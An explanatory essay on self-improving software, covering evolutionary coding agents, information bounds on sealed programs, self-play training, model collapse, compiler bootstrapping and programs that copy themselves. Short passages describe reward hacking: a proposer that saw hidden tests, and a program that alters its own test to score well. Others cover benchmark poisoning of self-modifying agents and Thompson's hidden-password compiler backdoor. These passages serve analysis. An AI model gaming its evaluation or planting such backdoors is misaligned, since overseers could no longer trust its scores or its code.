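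Some of the improvements also helped other base models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the score with that model rose only from 35.6% for the first agent to 36.8% for the best, so the gains sometimes depended on which model the system had used during its search.

The system couldn't alter the tests, but the model that proposed improvements on SWE-bench received the hidden tests for each task, so it could have suggested writing the answers into the system's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the records by hand and found no sign of this.

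They also cite AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented the same year, as a system that uses a model to propose new solutions in code. The Darwin Gödel Machine differs from a tool that only writes programs for other purposes because it also revises its own program.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes later variations on this design. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

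### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could change how an agent wrote code, but not the instructions for deciding what to improve, which its designers had written with coding in mind. This limit matters less for a coding agent than for one that writes poetry, because getting better at coding also makes an agent better at revising its own program.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the improvement procedure inside the program that the system can edit. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which revises both the task agent and itself. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It also has access to earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds remaining.

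They tested the system on two tasks outside coding. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median score from five runs of each version on tasks the agents hadn't seen.

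| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with a meta agent that never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, after people adapted it to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Making the procedure editable clearly helped here, but the difference from the version that people had adapted by hand wasn't statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the system replaced their work than that it surpassed it. On the Polyglot sample it scored 34.0%, close to the older system's 38.0%. The first agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format. Part of the later gain came from fixing the format, so the improvement looks larger than it was.

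The best evidence that the meta agents had learned something general comes from a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues kept each meta agent fixed and measured how much it could improve a task agent in 50 rounds. The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0. Meta agents from the earlier runs achieved 0.620 when they started with the original task agent. Transferring only the task agents from those runs gave 0.100. The original task agent had the same formatting problem as before, so some of the 0.620 may reflect the meta agents' skill at spotting such failures.

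The meta agents had also written tools for themselves, including a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. In one run the paper reviewer was too harsh, and a later revision made it accept 94% of papers, which cut its accuracy to 52%. The meta agent recorded in its memory that the change had gone too far, and set stricter rules for rejection in the next revision.

The advantage shrank over a longer search. After 200 rounds on mathematics grading, systems that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that began with the original reached 0.610, not a significant difference. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds in these experiments. The results show that software can improve the way it improves itself, but not that the process keeps accelerating.

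In the main experiments, the rule for picking parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues made it editable in a smaller study that started by picking parents at random. The system soon wrote rules that favoured high scores but gave a bonus to agents it had tried less often, a standard method invented by people. Its average score on the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random picking and 0.532 for the designers' rule. None of these differences was significant.

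*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents and a related system, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended" because their way of modifying themselves is editable. "Fully" is too strong for Hyperagents. According to its designers, it cannot change the evaluation, the task data, the base model or the number of rounds, and it could change how parents are chosen only in the smaller study.

The base model is an especially important fixed part, as a later attempt to run the system showed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because three other models, including the powerful DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes. They were studying how an attacker could contaminate self-modifying agents by poisoning the benchmarks that guide them. The attacker doesn't need to edit the agent's code, because the agent edits it in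 response to the benchmarks.

### Who wrote the code and who chose the aim

AI companies now report how much of their own development work their models do. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic says that, by its own count, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The figure records who wrote the code, not who chose its purpose. Shares of code are also a poor measure of influence, as the sorting program's short test shows.

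An index Anthropic published in September 2026 comes closer to measuring who directs the work. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias those models have about their own role could affect the result. Leading a project also doesn't require choosing its aim, just as a builder can lead the work on a house while the owner decides what to build.

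In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days. But it says "people still set our research priorities". In Castelfranchi's terms, OpenAI claims some executive autonomy for its system but no motivational autonomy.

A laboratory can change layers that its software can't. If Claude writes some of the code that trains the next Claude, the laboratory and its model are together changing their own base model, which neither Hyperagents nor the Darwin Gödel Machine can do. But this larger system includes people, as the self-repairing data centre did once we counted its technicians.

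### Whether a fixed part always remains

Zhang and colleagues write that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment or objective. That may be true of every system so far but not of every possible system. Ashby's complete rule is constant by definition, but it isn't a particular piece of software, so we can't learn from it what a designer still controls.

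Some code has to be running at any moment to do the revising, but the same code doesn't have to survive throughout. So it doesn't follow that some of the software must always escape revision. Two programs could take turns rewriting each other until neither had any of its original text left. The Gödel machine could, in principle, replace all its software without a second program.

A different problem arises if the program can change the test that produces its score. Suppose the shop's programmer lets the nightly run alter the practice lists and keep whichever lists give the best times. The program will soon test its routines on an empty list, which any routine can sort almost instantly. It will be working as designed and recording excellent times, but those times will no longer lead it to a good routine.

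Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping the evaluation fixed to avoid this kind of cheating, for safety, and so that different runs can be compared. These are good reasons for people to fix the evaluation, but they don't show that a system must have a fixed one. We need a constant standard to say that a system has improved, but an observer could keep it outside the system.

Hardware is fixed in current systems, but that may change too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems might modify their execution environment and eventually their hardware. For example, a robot could install a new processor in itself. It couldn't change the laws of physics that govern the processor, but neither can people, so this limit doesn't distinguish machines from people.

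A designer's influence can also outlast every part she made. The Gödel machine might replace all its original code, including its utility function, but the first replacement would have had to satisfy the original function. A system with no fixed parts therefore isn't necessarily independent of its designer.

There is more evidence of change in some layers than in others. The search procedure has become more editable since 2025, though even programs that mastered chess by playing against themselves kept a human-designed learning algorithm. In the systems researchers have built and tested in this area, people still set the score, and the software can't alter it. Each cell in the table shows who set a layer, then whether the system can alter it.

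| Layer | Gödel machine (a theoretical design) | Lancaster's web server | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The designer. Yes, if it can prove that its present score favours the change | The researchers and component developers. No | The researchers. No | The researchers. No |
| Tests | It uses proofs instead, and its rewards depend on the environment. It can't rewrite the incoming signals | Users, through live traffic. Only indirectly, by handling requests faster or slower | The researchers, who chose public benchmarks. No | The researchers. No |
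| Search procedure | The designer. Yes, with a proof | The researchers. No | The researchers. It can alter how an agent carries out a change, but not the archive or the choice of parents | The researchers. It can alter how it proposes and makes changes, and in one study how it picks parents |
| Base model and its data | None | None | The companies that trained the models. No | The companies that trained the models. No |
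| Language and interpreter | The designer. Yes, with a proof, where these are part of its software | The researchers. No | The researchers, who chose Python. No |
| Hardware and budget | The designer. No | Whoever runs the server. No | The researchers. No | The researchers. No, but it can decide how often to call the model within a time limit |

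## What a program can produce without outside input

To see how far a program can go beyond what somebody put into it, we can imagine sealing it so that nothing enters after it starts. The shop's nightly run isn't sealed, because it reads the clock. If the programmer changes it to count each routine's steps instead, and to calculate its alterations from a starting number in the code, the run has no outside input. It can still arrive at a fast routine that nobody wrote.

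Lovelace's objection suggests that this routine was in the program all along. Mathematicians can prove something close to that under one definition of information, but under others a program with no outside input can add a great deal of information.

### How much information a sealed program can add

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list every toss. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every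 string.

Now take a deterministic program p that gets no input. Its length is |p| bits, and log means the logarithm to base 2. We can limit the complexity of its state after t steps as follows:

1. Since nothing enters the program, p and t together settle its state.
2. We can therefore describe the state with an instruction, "run this program for this many steps and print its state", followed by p and t.
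3. The instruction has a fixed length, whatever p and t are.
4. The program takes |p| bits, including whatever marks its end.
5. Writing t in binary takes about log t bits.
6. A reader also has to know where t ends, so we first write down how many digits it has. That number has about log log t digits of its own. We write each of them twice, so that a pair of unequal digits can mark the end, which takes about 2 log log t bits.

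Adding these up gives

K(state after t steps) ≤ |p| + log t + 2 log log t + a constant

For a 10,000-bit program that has run for 2⁶⁰ steps, the bound is 10,000 + 60 + 11.8, or about 10,072 bits plus the constant. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take more than 36 years to run that many steps, and another 36 years would raise the bound by about one bit. The bound follows from a general rule that Finzi and colleagues write as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where x is the number of steps, f is the procedure of running the program p for that many steps, and c is a constant.

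The bound applies to the whole state, but part of a state can be more complex than the whole. A very short program can list every string of 50 bits, and most strings on the list take about 50 bits to describe. But the program doesn't single out any of them, so anyone who wants a particular string has to supply the missing information by giving its position in the list.

A sealed program's complexity can also grow for ever, though very slowly, because log t has no maximum. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) singles out open-ended processes whose complexity has no upper limit. Unbounded complexity alone is a modest achievement, because even a program that only counts upwards has it.

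### Why a random source counts as input

The first step of the derivation fails if the program can read from a device that measures electrical noise, because p and t no longer determine the state. A description of the state must also include the device's readings. If the device supplies 1,000 random bits a second and the program stores them, the state's complexity can rise by about 86 million bits in a day. These bits count as input because the program didn't calculate them, even though nobody chose them and they carry no information about the world.

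A formula that produces random-looking numbers doesn't have this effect. We can describe its output, however long, by giving the formula, its starting number and the length. The mathematician John von Neumann joked in 1951 that anyone who tried to produce random digits by arithmetic was in "a state of sin". Finzi and colleagues point out that people usually use such formulas when generating text with a language model, which makes the whole process deterministic.

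### Whether the bound measures the right thing

A program that filled a disk with noise would gain far more complexity than one that worked out how to play chess perfectly, because a short program could find a perfect strategy from the rules by trying every possible game, given enough time. But the noise is worth much less, because a program that needs a random string can use any other random string just as well, as *Organized Complexity* (2016) explains.

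The bound is correct, but under it, everything a program could eventually calculate counts as something the program already has. Turing rejected a similar assumption in his reply to Lovelace.

Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the computation needed to produce a string. It is roughly the time the string's shortest program takes to print it. A slightly longer program is sometimes much faster, so a more careful version, which *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes, allows any program up to a chosen number of bits longer than the shortest.

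| A million bits of | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| zeros | Low | Low |
| coin tosses | About a million bits | Low, because the shortest program simply contains them |
| perfect chess moves, for positions in a fixed order | Low | Enormous, unless there is a shortcut |

*Feasible Depth* states that no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one, a limit known as the slow growth law. A program without outside input can therefore produce something much deeper than itself, but only by running for a long time.

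*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) calls depth a measure of useful information, which seems to overstate what depth measures. A program could put a number through a scrambling formula a trillion times, and if there is no shortcut, the result will be deep but useless. Depth can also miss a valuable discovery. The shop's new routine may be so short that no program describes it more briefly, in which case its shortest program just prints it. The routine then counts as shallow, even if the search for it took a year.

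### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. They look for the program P that gives the shortest description of some data X, considering only programs that run within a time limit. The length of the description is

|P| + the expected value of log 1/P(X)

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data to someone who already has P's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call it the data's time-bounded entropy, and it measures what still looks random to the observer. The data's epiplexity is their name for the length of the best P, and it measures how much structure the observer can learn.

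Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to identify one. They ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

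| Rule | How the training went | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the rows as well as possible | Little | Little |
| 30 | The model made no progress | As much as possible | None |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computing | A medium amount | A lot |

The three programs are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so they have the same complexity bound. But only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

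A learner can acquire a skill that the program behind its data doesn't have. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to reason backwards from the clues to predict the name. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used a program to generate sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, then hid part of the table from a model trained on the sequences. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the generating program never did.

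The paper's proofs are weaker than its observations. Assuming that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, the paper proves that a short program can produce a large amount of apparent randomness. For structure, which it measures as epiplexity, it proves only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. It also warns that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

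### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It improved by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search procedure uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
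3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network to agree more closely with the search and with the results.

The rules of the game and AlphaZero's training program are short, so the bound implies that the trained network has low complexity if the program's random numbers come from a formula. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues think it would be a mistake to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

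DeepMind's researchers said that programs in this series learned "starting *tabula rasa*" (from a blank slate). Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called such claims overstated and argued that AI researchers need to give more attention to what is built in before learning starts. DeepMind supplied AlphaZero with the rules, the search procedure, the network's design and the training method.

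Marcus is right that the program doesn't start as a blank slate. The search matters especially, because it gives the network better moves to learn from. But none of the built-in parts contains a chess opening or a plan for an endgame, and people who had known the rules for centuries still played worse than the program.

### Absolute Zero and its successors

Language models need some equivalent of the rules that decide who has won. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used computer code for this. One language model both sets problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to do one of three things:

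- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output;
- write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs, together with a short description.

A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers. The model earns one point for a correct solution. For setting a problem, it earns 1 minus its success rate in trial attempts at that problem, or nothing if it always or never succeeds. Setting a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75.

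Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the system could have started without it. The system got far more from its base models, Qwen and Llama, which had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The table gives each model's average score on coding and mathematics tests.

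| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The method and the checker were the same each time, but the gain ranged from about 3 points to 13. The gain evidently depended a great deal on what people had already put into the base model.

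Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best rival trained on problems that people had selected. But that rival started from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same start. The problems it generated were nearly as good for training as the rival's 57,000 selected ones. The scores also can't show how much of the model's ability came from this training and how much was already partly present.

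In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), training starts without even one example in the store of problems. The system adds a new problem only if the model solves it sometimes but not always.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a model without any human writing. Their system searches for programs whose output is useful to learn from, and the model learns from that output. The programs run on a universal machine, which can carry out any computation. The model's predictions on several kinds of natural data improved steadily as the researchers used more computing for self-play.

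The researchers describe the work as an initial proof of concept, and steady improvement doesn't mean the model is good yet. But training used no natural data, so whatever helped the model came from computation and the researchers' design. This is better evidence than Absolute Zero that a program can generate its own useful training material, because there was no trained base model to supply it.

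### Training on a model's own output

Self-generated data can also make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations. The later models gradually lost information about the original data, beginning with the rarest cases.

Suppose one in a hundred messages to a shop is in Welsh, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 100 messages. There is a 37% chance that none of them will be in Welsh. If none are, a second model that learns only from those messages will never write Welsh, and neither will later models that each learn only from the previous one's messages.

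Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, gives a formal version of the problem. In each round, a model learns from a mixture:

training data = α × outside signal + (1 − α) × the model's own output

If α is 0 and the model copies its own output perfectly, the model stays the same. In practice it learns from a limited sample, so rare cases disappear and random errors accumulate with nothing to correct them. If α stays above some fixed minimum, the outside signal keeps pulling the model back towards the real data. With perfect copying and α at 0.1, for example, the difference between the model and the real data shrinks by a tenth each round, so about an eighth of it remains after 20 rounds. Zenil concludes that models degrade when α falls towards 0.

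Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) leaves this condition out of its headline. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* replies that Zenil himself calls his result conditional, and that the result concerns a closed loop nobody is building.

That last claim is slightly too strong, because some systems come close. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero, which generates questions for which its answers are uncertain and trains on labels it also generates. According to *J-Zero* (2026), R-Zero's performance peaks in the second round and then declines.

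J-Zero adds a judge, a model that scores the answers and keeps learning with the rest of the system. The system improved in every round up to the tenth, by which point it had gained 9.47 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on tasks without them. A changing judge can therefore support improvement for a while, but we can't infer from ten rounds what happens in the long run.

Zenil's "outside signal" also differs from input. It includes a simulator's results and an external checker's verdicts, because the model's beliefs don't affect them. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the singularity has an eigen limit*, uses the same point to explain why AlphaZero improves while a model that only imitates itself doesn't. The rules of the game determine what counts as winning. They are outside AlphaZero's network but inside the program, so the network gets a reliable signal even though nothing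 enters the program during play.

This weakens Zenil's link between autonomy and collapse. He assumes that a system needing less and less human or environmental input must end up with α close to 0. But a program that searches for mathematical proofs could run for a century with a built-in proof checker and no people, and α would never have to fall. His argument is more persuasive for everyday language, where nobody has a perfect checker and a learned one may drift along with the model.

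The table shows in what sense each kind of training produces something new. If the random numbers come from formulas, none of these systems can exceed the complexity bound.

| System | What it starts with | What checks it | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules, a search procedure and an untrained network | The rules | Strategies that people didn't know, which take a great deal of computing to find |
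| Absolute Zero | One trivial program and a trained language model | The Python interpreter | Problems nobody set, and better reasoning that may owe much to human writing |
| Cowsik and colleagues' system | A universal machine and an untrained model | The output of the programs it finds | Learnable structure that helps to predict data neither part has seen |
| J-Zero | A trained language model | A judge that learns with it | Better answers, at least for ten rounds |
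| A model that imitates its own output | A trained model | Nothing | Accidental changes, with a loss of variety |

Zenil also uses a theorem called the data processing inequality to argue that a model can't gain information about the world by processing its own output. Finzi and colleagues object that such results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Both points are right, but about different kinds of knowledge. With enough time, a sealed program can discover a chess opening that no person has thought of, because the opening follows from rules it already has, but it can't find out that one of the shop's customers moved house yesterday. Even if it printed her new address by chance, nothing inside the program could show that it was correct.

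## Whether all human-written code could be removed

Sealing a program keeps new input out but doesn't remove what its programmer wrote. Independence from all outside programming could mean that the program no longer contains any human-written code, or that no such code appears anywhere in its history. The first condition is surprisingly easy to meet on a small scale, but the second is much harder because replacing a line of code doesn't change where the replacement came from.

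### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program that translates other programs from source code, which people can read, into machine code, the numbers that a processor carries out. Programmers have even written the compiler for the language C in C. This sounds circular, because translating the first C compiler would seem to require a C compiler. The way around it is to start with something cruder. Suppose the shop's programmer invents a language of her own, and eventually lets software take over the work:

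1. She writes a simple compiler directly in machine code.
2. She writes the source code of a better compiler in her new language, and translates it with the simple one.
3. She uses the better compiler to translate its own source code. The result doesn't need the simple compiler, so she deletes it.
4. A program like the nightly run changes a line of the source code, translates it with the current compiler, and keeps the new version if it passes her tests.
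5. The program repeats this until it has replaced every line.

The compiler's source code no longer contains any lines written by its original programmer. But each version was compiled by an earlier one, going back to the machine code she wrote by hand, and something from an early version can survive in later compiled versions after it has disappeared from the source code.

Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave a harmless example. C programmers write a backslash followed by n to mean a new line, which the computer stores as a number. The compiler's source code contains an instruction to translate backslash-n as backslash-n, without giving the number. This works because the compiler that translates the source code already has the number. To add backslash-v, for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes its number, 11, in the source code and translates the code into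 a new compiler. She can then replace the 11 with backslash-v and translate the code again with the new compiler. The number is no longer in the source code, but each compiler builds it into the next. Thompson called this the closest thing to a "learning" program he had seen.

The same method can hide harmful code. In Thompson's second example, a programmer changes the compiler to add a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Another change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler. After translating this version once, the programmer can delete both changes from the source code, and later compilers will still contain them.

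To establish that a system contains no human-written code, we would therefore have to examine its machine code as well as its source code. But the trick might fail once the nightly run had changed enough lines, because it depends on the compiler recognising the source code of a compiler. Compiling the clean source code with an unrelated compiler would also remove the trick, provided nobody had tampered with that compiler.

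### Tracing software back to 357 bytes

Most software has a history that nobody can fully inspect. Guix, a project that distributes free software, used to build its whole system from ready-made machine code. According to *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018), there were about 250 megabytes of it, and checking that much was next to impossible. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the developers later replaced most of it with a program of 357 bytes, called hex0. The process works roughly like this:

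1. Hex0 turns pairs of typed digits into bytes, which is just enough to build a slightly more capable translator.
2. That translator builds another, and so on, up to a program that can translate a simple form of C.
3. This program builds Mes, which includes a better C compiler.
4. Mes builds a modified version of TinyCC, a small compiler.
5. TinyCC builds an old version of GCC, the standard compiler for systems of this kind, which makes it possible to build newer versions and everything else.

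More than 22,000 software packages now start from those 357 bytes. Hex0 is machine code, but the Guix manual counts it as source code because each byte corresponds to a pair of digits in a text that people can read. The chain still has gaps, because a program of about 25 megabytes directs the first steps and the developers had yet to deal with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Guix builds a large system starting from very little unreadable code. It doesn't remove any human-written code, because people wrote the source code for every stage. Its developers want this because they are trying to trace every program back to text that somebody can check.

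Containing human-written code is different from descending from it, because the first depends on what is in a program now and the second depends on its history. Thompson recalls that he and his colleague Dennis Ritchie once accidentally wrote the same 20-line program. The two versions matched character for character, even though neither descended from the other.

No later change to a program can undo its descent from human-written code. This doesn't matter on a structural account of autonomy, but it might on a historical one. A program with no human code in its history would have to begin some other way, and it could begin by chance only if a very short program were enough. The odds that 357 random bytes would match hex0 are one in a number with 860 digits. But a program that only copies itself can be much shorter, and there are many ways to write one.

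### Programs that nobody wrote

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested whether self-copying programs could arise from random ones. Their main experiment uses a simple language called BFF, and works as follows:

1. The computer creates 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes.
2. In each round, it pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end.
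3. It runs each joined pair as a single program, for up to 8,192 steps.
4. It splits the result into two programs again and returns them to the collection.
5. In most versions, it also changes a few bytes at random.

BFF has only ten instructions, which move between positions in memory, add or subtract 1, copy a single byte, or repeat a loop. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a program can overwrite its partner. The system doesn't score programs or copy whole ones. A program spreads only if running it happens to overwrite its partners' bytes with its own. One self-copier that arose this way used a loop to copy its instructions one at a time in reverse order, which worked because the program was a palindrome.

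The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often self-copiers took over.

| Version | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Standard, about 16,000 rounds | 40% |
| Standard, 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| 128 rounds, with one hand-written self-copier added at the start | 22% |
| About 16,000 rounds, with no random changes and a fixed order of pairings | About 50% |

The second row suggests that random starting programs seldom include a self-copier. It could miss some, because most self-copiers die out before they spread (third row), but far too few to explain the 40%. The last row shows that random changes aren't necessary either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

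Later work, partly by the same researchers at Google, casts doubt on this explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) detected self-copiers directly by running each program with random partners for five generations and checking how much of it survived. They then counted how many programs they had to test before the first self-copier appeared. It took about 5 million when programs interacted, and 29 million when the researchers drew every byte at random and let nothing interact. But it took only 450,000 when half of the bytes they drew were instructions, and 94,000 when they added the value 64 to the instructions.

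So interaction isn't an especially good way to find self-copiers, although they need it to take over. The fastest method also relied the most on human knowledge, since the researchers added 64 to help a 64-byte program find the start of its partner. Even so, nobody wrote the self-copiers under any of these methods. The basic finding is also older than BFF, since *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that Koza had found self-copying Lisp programs by random search. By contrast, Tierra, a well-known earlier system, began with a self-copier that its designer wrote.

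People still made many choices in these experiments, including the length of the programs, how they meet and how long each pair runs. The most important was the language. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that *Computational Life* relies on a fixed interpreter. The programs can overwrite everything in their shared memory, but they can't change what an instruction does.

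Whoever picks the language can make self-copying programs almost certain to appear or very rare, without writing any. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over in nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ self-copier the researchers managed to write by hand was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant of the language in which a self-copier needed only 25 bytes, and still none appeared.

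### Whether useful software can evolve from scratch

Copying itself helps a program last, but doesn't make it do anything people want. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) argued that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He called software non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant without starting from an existing version of the program, though existing code libraries were allowed. He thought the main obstacle was the amount of computing required. One project he criticised had needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi".

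Two years later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) came closer. It evolved machine-learning programs with three parts, one to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. All three parts began empty. The system repeatedly picked a small random group of programs, copied the best one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. The changes used 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics.

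In one experiment, an evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's settings to reduce its errors. The researchers had made this result more likely by generating the tasks with neural networks and allowing only the operations that such a network needs. A later experiment allowed many more operations and had the programs sort small photographs into two categories. After the researchers tuned its numerical constants, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a simple neural network that people had designed.

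Evolution made a difference here, because only about one random program in 10 million was good enough even for the simple task of fitting a straight-line relationship. But the researchers chose the tasks, the score and the division into three parts. They also acknowledge that their design still favours some kinds of program. For instance, a program handles one example at a time and can't contain loops, which makes some common techniques hard to discover. An experienced programmer might write a simple neural network in about an hour, so it is debatable whether this result refutes Yampolskiy.

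*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) combined self-copying with useful work, which meant calculating a formula, in some cases with squares or cubes. The experiment started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, run on a simulated Z80, a real processor. The system never copied programs, but calculating its formula correctly raised a program's chance of meeting a partner from 30% to as much as 100%.

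The first successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for calculation, so the programs solved fewer formulas as these self-copiers spread. Later ones used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory at once, which left space for both copying and calculation. When the researchers removed this instruction and similar ones, the programs eventually evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time, but it spread much more slowly. The Z80's designers had therefore supplied part of the copying mechanism, though the programs could evolve self-copying without it.

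Solving the harder formulas also depended on how the researchers divided up the population. Separate groups, each with its own formula and occasional contact with the others, solved many more formulas than isolated populations that were each 32 times as large as a group. The system solved more of the hard formulas when the researchers built copying into it than when the programs had to evolve their own.

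A programmer might well need an hour to fit self-copying and a cubic formula into 32 bytes, so these programs may satisfy Yampolskiy's definition. But he was looking for software that could replace full-time programmers, and these programs are still far from that. They also needed a score to become useful. Without one, *Computational Life* produced programs that copied themselves but did no work that anyone had asked for.

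Evolution now produces much more complicated software when a language model proposes the changes. For example, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* used AlphaEvolve with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to improve programs that model learning. Such work might technically be "from scratch" under Yampolskiy's definition if a language model counts as an existing library. But the model learned from code that people wrote, so even its new suggestions derive from human code.

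Human help is hard to give up because there are so many possible programs. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) explains that people have traditionally made the search for a program manageable by designing a special language or writing part of the program themselves. Language models replace these contributions with knowledge from a much larger body of human work.

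### What would still come from outside

Suppose somebody did evolve a large, useful program from random bytes. It would still need instructions with definite effects, a machine to run on and a supply of energy. Marcin Schroeder, of Akita International University, adds a less obvious requirement, which is somebody to interpret the symbols. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes one symbol at a time.
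2. Its input and output are therefore rows of separate symbols, such as 1, 0, 0.
3. Nothing in the machine combines these symbols into a number. As a binary number, 100 is four, and as a decimal number it is one hundred.
4. A person has to decide which number it is.
5. Therefore computation of this kind isn't autonomous.

Schroeder distinguishes his view from that of the philosopher John Searle, who held that nothing counts as a computer unless an observer treats it as one. Schroeder thinks the machine's individual steps need no observer, and that a different kind of machine might interpret its own input and output. Such a machine would need a component that combines separate symbols into a whole. He has described this component mathematically, but says it is an open question how to build one.

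Schroeder's argument works well for a calculator, whose display means nothing to the calculator, but less well for a machine that acts on its results. If a motor turns four times whenever it receives 100, the symbols function as four in that machine, whatever an onlooker thinks. Schroeder could reply that an engineer set up this connection, much as he says that a computer matching fingerprints to names relies on associations that a programmer prepared. But that wouldn't show that a person has to interpret the symbols each time the machine runs.

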